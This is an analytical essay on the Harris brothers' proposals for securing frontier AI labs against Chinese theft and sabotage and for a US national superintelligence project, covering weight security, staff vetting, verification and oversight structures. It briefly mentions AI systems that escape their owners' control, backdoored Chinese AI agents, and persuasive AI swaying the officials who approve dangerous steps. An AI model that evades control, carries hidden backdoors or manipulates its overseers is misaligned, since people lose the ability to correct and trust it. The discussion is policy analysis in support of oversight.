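The brothers argue that to protect its model weights, a lab must guard against theft and sabotage together. If saboteurs disable its only secure data center, the lab must either stop work and fall behind or move its model to a site where it is easier to steal. Some of the security specialists they interviewed thought a rival state would most likely wait until an American lab was close to superintelligence, then steal its model, sabotage its equipment and finish the work itself.

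This argument holds only in a race, because a lab that could wait could lock its weights away until the repairs were done. The brothers credit this qualification to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks.

### Security Level 5

Security at AI labs is usually measured on a five-level scale that RAND published in 2024. Security Level 3 (SL3) should stop criminals, terrorists and rogue insiders. SL4 should stop most standard operations by the leading state hackers, and SL5 should withstand their top-priority operations. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares such an operation to 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and expertise years ahead of anything public. The draft standard requires cutting the network off from the outside world and physically limiting how fast data can leave the area that holds the model weights, in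 case every other defense fails.

A security expert who works with frontier labs told the Harris brothers that even SL4 would take at least 1.5 to 2 years and a massive investment. SL5 would almost certainly need new buildings. Servers must be well away from the inner and outer walls to contain leaking signals, which changes the layout of the whole campus. The chips need security features that can't be added after manufacture, and every important part needs a trusted supplier. Several teams were studying whether an existing site could be converted and had tentatively concluded that it could not. Since a data center can take well over a year to build, the brothers thought construction might have to begin within months.

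Later work mostly agrees. Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's scale, wrote in August 2025 that no existing facility could make full use of frontier AI while defending it against the most capable states. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* puts the cost of full-scale SL5 sites at tens of billions of dollars. Nevo's essay links to the brothers' report, so it is not entirely independent. It also asks the government to assess whether existing sites could be converted. Thiergart and colleagues, whose contributors include OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, say labs cannot retrofit the slowest parts of SL5 at short notice. They aim to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029.

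RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic about sites that only run finished models, concluding that builders could construct SL5 versions now with proven technology. But these sites would have fixed software and few outside connections, which suits some government work much better than it suits training new models.

The labs remain far from SL5. By the expert's estimate, a major effort begun when the brothers' report came out in April 2025 would have reached SL4 between October 2026 and April 2027 at the earliest. Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, from December 2026, relayed a report that security assessments had put both companies below Level 3.

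Government standards are not ready either. Guo and Tomlinson cover the computing equipment but leave buildings, supply chains and staff to later work. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) applies the 2024 plan's argument about incentives to SL5 and concludes that companies will not reach that level alone.

### Has China penetrated every lab?

Harris and Harris write that all frontier labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", referring to the Chinese Communist Party. The public cases they cite are narrower: Chinese hackers sent deceptive emails to OpenAI employees, a former Google engineer passed AI trade secrets to Chinese firms, and state-backed hackers obtained a Microsoft key that opened encrypted customer data. These cases show that China is interested and capable, but none involved the theft of a frontier model's weights.

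Newer cases do not close the gap. Stan (2026), in *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*, describes a group that impersonated an Anthropic employee, but the group was trying to steal the logins of AI policy experts. Sexton (2026), in *How Many Foreign Workers at US AI Firms Are Spies?*, a post on the conservative site Hot Air, says OpenAI found a spy at its office, but the site tags the story with Saudi Arabia, not China.

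The public record is probably incomplete, because most AI companies do not have to report breaches. IAPS notes that OpenAI chose not to tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker had no link to a foreign government. The brothers also told Perrigo that thieves had taken intellectual property from a leading company's AI data center, but gave no details that would let anyone check the claim.

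The claim that every lab is "penetrated" therefore rests on the judgment of people such as an unnamed former defense official with long counterintelligence experience. How plausible it is depends on what "penetrated" means. If a lab has 1,000 employees and each independently has a 0.3% chance of passing secrets to China, the chance that at least one does so is about 95%. Greg Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Perrigo that criminal gangs had already accessed Nvidia's intellectual property, and that Chinese intelligence is far more capable. This makes it easy to believe that each lab has one informant or intruder, but that person might know very little.

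Harris and Harris advise assuming that the Chinese government knows every algorithmic secret at every American lab and has passed these secrets to China's leading AI companies. If that is right, it is unclear why Chinese models still trail the best American ones by some months.

Limited compute is a good answer, because a lab with the same methods as its rival but a tenth of the computing power will usually build a weaker model. The brothers cite the chief executive of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese lab, who named US export controls on chips as the main limit on Chinese progress. A strong Chinese model doesn't prove theft either, since DeepSeek made its training more than ten times as efficient with techniques it then published.

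The need for compute is a weaker objection to the claim that governments regularly steal weights, because a thief who has the weights does not need to train the model. With stolen weights, Chinese companies could in principle match the newest American models almost at once, although they would still need a lot of chips to serve many customers. A lab's security official used this reasoning in 2024, telling a colleague that nobody in China could have stolen the lab's work because no Chinese model resembled it. The brothers told The Washington Times they were puzzled that labs expected thieves to flaunt what they had stolen.

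They have a point, because an intelligence agency might keep a stolen model to itself. But such a theft would not help Chinese companies catch up, and we could not tell from their public models whether it had happened. The evidence justifies planning for spies in every lab, but it does not show that China has everything.

The labs' response has changed since 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic did not answer the newspaper's questions and Google DeepMind said that safety had always been a core part of its work. By late 2026, companies such as OpenAI were training staff in counterintelligence, according to The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026), and labs were hiring from US intelligence agencies, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials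 told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology.

### Vetting the staff

A senior researcher told the Harris brothers that well over half the researchers at frontier labs were born abroad and that many were Chinese nationals. According to the brothers' intelligence sources, China's Ministry of State Security presses people to spy by threatening their relatives or property in China. The ministry starts with small punishments, such as limiting a relative's health care, and may escalate to imprisonment. The sources said it also pressures ethnic Chinese abroad, including some US citizens.

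For a national project, the brothers propose checks on employees' family locations and travel, continuous monitoring of their communications, and inspections of personal phones and laptops. They consider the government's clearance process too slow and want faster private checks that use more sources, including public records and advertising data. They propose an executive order that would let labs hire and fire based on these checks without being sued for wrongful dismissal. They also want the government to expand Limited Access Authorization, a program that helps national laboratories hire foreigners, so that recruiting abroad can continue.

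These proposals make ethnic profiling more likely. If investigators believe that China targets people by ethnicity, they may treat Chinese ancestry itself as a warning sign, and talented researchers may leave or never apply. Even an accurate check could harm many innocent people. Suppose three of a lab's 1,000 employees are passing on secrets, and a check catches all three but also wrongly flags 2% of the rest. That would be about 20 innocent people, and if family in China counted against them, many would probably be of Chinese descent. Limiting lawsuits would remove one way for people wrongly flagged to correct the mistake.

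The Harris brothers call Chinese researchers "invaluable" to American technology and admit that stricter security trades off directly against talent. They say they are concerned about the leverage China has over people with relatives or property within its reach, which is a better test than ancestry. They also expect many of the best researchers to accept remote sites and close surveillance because they see their work as a calling. But the brothers do not estimate how many would refuse, or propose an appeal for people who fail the checks.

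Later proposals also acknowledge the drawbacks of stricter vetting. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that the highest levels of protection for ideas, which could include limits on researchers' travel and communication, would probably reshape how labs operate. Nevo thinks enhanced screening may need exceptions in employment law and points to the nuclear industry as a precedent. Thiergart and colleagues would base the depth of vetting on how much access a person has to protected models and critical systems, so a researcher who never handles them would face only basic checks. They leave open whether private companies can vet people well enough for SL5 without the government's help.

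## A national superintelligence project and the race with China

Better security is one part of a larger strategy in *America's Superintelligence Project*. Harris and Harris do not say outright that the United States should launch a national project. They ask what one would have to do to succeed, and their answer depends on four premises:

- Whoever first builds and controls a superintelligence gains a decisive, possibly permanent advantage.
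- Controlling one may be impossible, and nobody yet knows how to do it.
- China will not keep a deal that the United States cannot verify, and the tools for verifying one do not exist.
- Progress that China can steal gives the United States no lead.

The brothers conclude that the United States must delay China, secure its own labs, and only then advance towards a superintelligence it can control. Without security, faster American research would help China at least as much as the United States. American agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies, so a breakthrough at a private lab might reach the Chinese military before it reaches the American government.

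Delaying China matters because research on controlling superintelligence takes time. In *Securing Superintelligence*, a 2025 interview with Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Edouard said that a country can lengthen its lead by speeding up or by slowing its rival, and that speeding up adds risk. Suppose American labs are two years from superintelligence and Chinese labs are three. The United States could stop just short of superintelligence and spend the third year on control research. If American labs went six months faster, they could study advanced models sooner, but they would still have only three years to solve control before China reached superintelligence. Delaying China by six months would give them three and a half years.

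The brothers redacted most of their methods for delaying China, but they say the project must work with an offensive counterintelligence team from the first day and should use new AI capabilities against rivals as they become available. Until control looks solvable, they would build only the narrowest tools that could give the United States a lasting advantage.

They also want to keep the option of not building superintelligence. They think better intelligence about Chinese AI might make that possible, though they redacted the explanation. One plausible reason is that a government will be afraid to stop if it cannot tell how close its rival is to superintelligence. Even with that intelligence, if China were close, the United States would need a way to stop it, by agreement or by force.

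### Is the race worth winning?

The brothers' first premise is that superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage, which former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner also argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Situational Awareness. But Edouard told Labenz that with today's methods of control, a superintelligence might not give its owner much of an advantage, because "it's gonna do its own thing". Winning is therefore valuable only if the winner also solves control, and if neither country can, both have a reason to stop.

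Labenz read the brothers' findings as a warning against a national project. He was put off by the number of weaknesses to fix, the compromises with American values and the concentration of power. He would rather try to rebuild trust with China, however unlikely that is to work, because he thinks Americans share far more with Chinese people than with AI systems. Brakel (2024) also argues in *Panda vs. Eagle* that cooperation would serve American interests better than rivalry.

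The brothers replied that people tend to accept one hard fact and ignore another. Many people who worry about losing control of AI assume that a deal with China must be possible, because otherwise nobody could slow down. Many national security officials know that China breaks agreements, so they assume that the United States must race and that someone will work out how to control AI along the way. The brothers accept both dangers and call the problem "over-constrained".

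Labenz also suggested that one lab leader could start a wider change by making a commitment to a different course that required sacrifice. Edouard thought this might work if the leader also published frightening results from a new model. Jeremie expected that China would already have stolen the model, and that the US government would respond by racing harder.

### A deal nobody can check

Harris and Harris write that no national security professional they have spoken to takes cooperation with China or Russia seriously. They cite Russia's violations of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and China's refusal to discuss its growing nuclear arsenal. These are weak examples of Chinese cheating, because Russia, not China, broke the treaty, and China has never accepted a treaty limit on the size of its arsenal.

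Other sources offer better evidence. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) says China has consistently taken the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to avoid enforcement. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026), who leads a research team on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, recalls hopes around a meeting between Presidents Obama and Xi that China might stop hacking for commercial gain. Lohn hears less optimism today.

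Still, a country can benefit from cheating on a trade agreement, but not from secretly building a machine it cannot control. China's leaders would have their own reason to keep a deal if they expected to lose control of the machine, but an enormous incentive to cheat if they expected to keep it. The brothers' evidence about past agreements does not show which outcome China's leaders expect.

On-chip verification could make trust less important. The brothers favor research on tamper-proof enclosures for AI chips, with an added chip that checks what goes in and out. Jeremie told Labenz that the main problem is how long chips take to design and manufacture. Edouard's contacts doubted that an enclosure could survive sustained attack by a government with full control of the chips. Even so, Edouard would spend "a few billion bucks" on the chance that it works, and both brothers want to use advanced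 AI to speed up the research.

The brothers' findings suggest a cruder method, which is to use satellites to help check a limit on very large sites. Everyone they asked agreed that the United States could not hide a superintelligence data center because it would use too much energy, and China would presumably have the same problem. Jeremie accepted that this method might work for now, but expected it to become harder as developers learn to spread training across many places. A deal based on watching large sites might therefore be possible sooner than one based on chips, but would probably not last as long.

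### Delay and escalation

The brothers admit that a race could "escalate without limit", even to nuclear war, though they think mutual sabotage is more likely. They argue that the present course is also dangerous, because a private lab close to superintelligence would provoke China anyway. According to their sources, Russia and China already carry out low-level sabotage in the United States. Edouard told Labenz that fear of retaliation does more than defense to keep the peace between major powers, which he compared to gangs in Chicago. Jeremie thinks the United States has encouraged attacks by failing to respond to them.

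This is a good argument for punishing attacks, but a weaker one for delaying China. A threat of retaliation works only if the other side can avoid punishment by holding back. If the United States sabotages Chinese AI no matter what China does, China gains nothing by holding back. The brothers also warn that planting backdoors in Chinese models could itself cause a loss of control.

Better defenses could make the remaining attacks more violent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of ballistic attack would deter them, which would be dangerously unstable. The brothers want security strong enough to force attackers to reveal themselves, and Edouard's example of a visible attack was a cruise missile. Such security would probably lead to fewer attacks, but each would be harder to answer without starting a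 war.

### How hard is China racing?

A declared American project could also reduce the time that a lead is meant to provide. In the earlier example, the United States is 24 months from superintelligence and China is 36. If news of the project made China work 25% faster, China would need about 29 months, and the lead would shrink from twelve months to five. Harris and Harris expect China to respond by speeding up, but doubt that it could try much harder than it already does.

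The Harrises' main evidence is a Chinese plan to invest 1 trillion yuan in AI infrastructure, which they value at $275 billion. At the market rate of about 7.3 yuan to the dollar, the plan is worth $137 billion. The brothers use a rate of 3.64, based on an estimate that 3.64 yuan buys as much in China as a dollar buys in the United States. That rate suits wages and construction, but not imported chips, for which China pays the full dollar price. If half the money went to imports, the total would be about $206 billion. Edouard defended the higher figure by saying that China builds everything itself, and Jeremie added that it also buys American chips and that "it's a balance".

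The lower rate is also an average across the whole economy, including services such as haircuts that are much cheaper in China, so it probably overstates how much advanced machinery the money buys. The brothers do not say how many years the plan covers, while they expected the largest American cloud companies to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025 alone. The plan shows that China is serious about AI, but not that it is already racing as hard as it can.

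They also cite reports that DeepSeek took some employees' passports and that would-be investors had to go through Communist Party officials. Edouard thinks the party had little involvement in DeepSeek before the end of 2024, because the company's founder's complaints about export controls undercut the party's claim that the controls did not work. The passport and investor restrictions suggest that China now treats the company as a national asset.

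Lohn thinks American companies are trying to build the most capable systems at any cost, while Chinese companies offer cheap, open models that are good enough for many uses and can spread around the world. When Labenz asked about these open models, Jeremie replied that nobody outside China knows what it keeps back. He suspects that Chinese officials approve the general strategy, partly to flood the market and perhaps to win trust for AI agents with hidden backdoors. Lohn and Jeremie could both be right, since China could give away some models and keep better ones. But if Lohn is right about China's priorities, it could speed up its work on the most capable systems, and an American declaration might persuade it to do so.

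### Who would run the project

The brothers would give oversight to the Department of Energy, which has experience with supercomputers, secure sites and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Frontier labs would do the technical work, while officials oversaw security, control and the chain of command. The department would not run the project day to day, which most of the specialists the brothers interviewed, including some inside the government, thought the government would do badly.

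In December 2024, the department's officials told the brothers that nobody could assemble more than one gigawatt of power at one site within a couple of years. The brothers believe three to five gigawatts is feasible with large gas turbines, enough to power about two million H100 chips. They suspect the officials had considered only low-carbon energy. To build that quickly, the brothers propose exempting secure sites from some environmental reviews and limiting lawsuits that cause delay.

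They expect the project to cost well over $300 billion a year, too much for the government to pay alone. Private investors would therefore fund capabilities and share the profits from any model that the project could sell securely. The government would pay for security, control and oversight, which earn investors nothing. Congress would let the project carry unspent money from one year to the next, so that budget disputes could not freeze its work. Investors would have a stake in the difficult decision of whether a model is safe to sell, because they would earn nothing from it until someone decided that it was.

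Major decisions, such as whether to start a dangerous training run, would need approval from several leaders representing strategy, security and control. A full-time expert on control would report directly to the project's leadership, and overseers could talk to researchers without going through managers. As in nuclear command, operators could make some urgent decisions themselves, while other decisions would go to someone with more democratic accountability. Once models became persuasive enough, nobody would be allowed to use them alone.

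### Would the checks hold?

Nuclear command is an imperfect model for controlling a superintelligence, because the person launching a nuclear weapon chooses little more than where to aim and whether to fire, while a superintelligence could act on almost any written instruction. An official approving an instruction would have to foresee what the system might do with it. The brothers recognize this problem but leave it unresolved, along with the question of how many people should have to approve a major decision.

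Requiring several approvals also helps only if the people giving them judge independently. If three independent officials each wrongly approve a dangerous step one time in ten, all three will approve it one time in a thousand. If the officials answer to the same boss or listen to the same persuasive AI, all three could approve it nearly one time in ten.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes that Congress give a technical board legal power to block new training runs or wider permissions for a system. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause. These measures would restrain leaders more than an expert who reports to them would. But someone still has to enforce a legal order, and the brothers write that democratic checks "simply fall apart in the face of superintelligence".

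The Harris brothers' proposals therefore seem most useful before superintelligence is built, while the project still needs many people who could refuse to cooperate. The brothers expect automated research to remove that safeguard and perhaps leave one person in control of a lab's most advanced work. They argue that a superintelligence under Xi Jinping would have no democratic checks. That is a reason to prefer American control, but it does not show that an American project would stay accountable.

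### Other plans for the same race

In "The Project," part IV of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicts that some kind of government AGI project will exist by 2027 or 2028. Like the brothers, he thinks private labs cannot protect superintelligence from China, and he expects companies to work under something like a defense contract. But he presents the project as inevitable, while the brothers focus on measures they would want even without one. He also trusts existing institutions more than they do to control the project's leaders. He would offer other countries, including non-democracies, a share of the benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects. The brothers promise benefits to allies, but rule out any deal that depends on trusting China.

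The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went further towards an open race. According to MeriTalk, the commission's top recommendation in November 2024 was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* reports that the government would give leading AI companies long-term contracts and funding. The brothers cite the recommendation as a sign of growing interest in a national project, but their strategy would forbid racing ahead before the labs are secure, and might end with a decision not to build superintelligence.

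The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a memo to the president, calls for several projects at once, including one led by a general at a military base near Washington. The brothers would concentrate investment in a single project, which leaves fewer sites to defend but gives more power to fewer people. The memo also asks for ways to destroy or delay AGI systems that rivals have weaponized against the United States, while the brothers would start delaying China before it has weaponized one.

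Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which each power deters the others from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage their projects. The brothers instead want to hold China back while the United States keeps a substantial lead. Edouard praised the proposal for making the case for active sabotage, but his intelligence contacts doubted that a country could make its data centers secure enough to stop terrorists while leaving them vulnerable to rival states. Governments train and equip criminal groups and other proxies, so non-state attackers may have nearly the same tools as states.

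### From a regulator to a secured project

The brothers' 2024 plan relied on a licensing agency and a treaty. A year later, they wanted a secured national project and treated international agreements as a distant option. They had the same two main fears and still believed that market incentives would not produce enough security or control research. They also still wanted tighter export controls and chips that could help enforce agreements. The first plan did not explain why China would join a treaty, and in the new strategy they say that for now it would not.

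Some insiders had wanted a national project earlier. While the brothers were researching the 2024 plan, a lab researcher took Jeremie aside on a tour and asked him to recommend nationalization. The brothers considered that extreme at the time. After Aschenbrenner's essay appeared in June 2024, they decided that someone should work out what a national project would involve, whether or not it was a good idea.

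Politics may also have influenced the change. Jeremie told Labenz that the Trump administration valued builders over cautious regulators, and that AI safety advocates had been wrong to discourage people from discussing AGI with officials. He thought the administration knew there were real risks but had not yet decided what to do about them. The brothers also had a much larger public audience by then. Labenz said millions had heard them on Joe Rogan's podcast about a year earlier.

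### Chips, copying and a slower pace

The brothers think export controls are too narrow. The rules they studied limited some countries to 50,000 advanced chips but did not count orders of fewer than 1,700. A buyer could exceed the limit by placing 30 orders of 1,699 chips, or 50,970 in all. The brothers would replace lists of banned buyers with lists of approved ones, and restrict broader categories of chips so that China could not design around each specification.

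Evidence from 2026 supports their concern about evasion. Lohn told the US-China commission in April that Chinese companies had smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of restricted AI chips. But he said China had bought none of the chips the United States had allowed since loosening its controls in late 2025, apparently to support its own industry. So Chinese companies want more American chips than their government wants them to buy, and looser American rules may not bring the two countries closer.

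Lohn also reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had all accused China of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This exposes a gap in the brothers' strategy, because a customer can copy some of a model's abilities through ordinary use even if its weights never leave a secure building. The project would pay investors by selling access to some of its models, and rivals could use that access for distillation. It would have to limit access, detect suspicious use, or sell only models that it was willing to let China imitate.

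Before his 2026 call for pacing the frontier, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had argued that democracies should use an early lead over China to build a larger one, and Jeremie expressed sympathy for this view in the Cognitive Revolution interview. Building a lead is compatible with pacing if the lead comes from denying China resources and the leader uses some of it to work on safety. Anthropic argues that the United States should not make it easier for China to catch up, particularly with American compute. Export controls could therefore provide some of the time the brothers want, with less risk of escalation than sabotage, although smuggling and distillation would shorten it.
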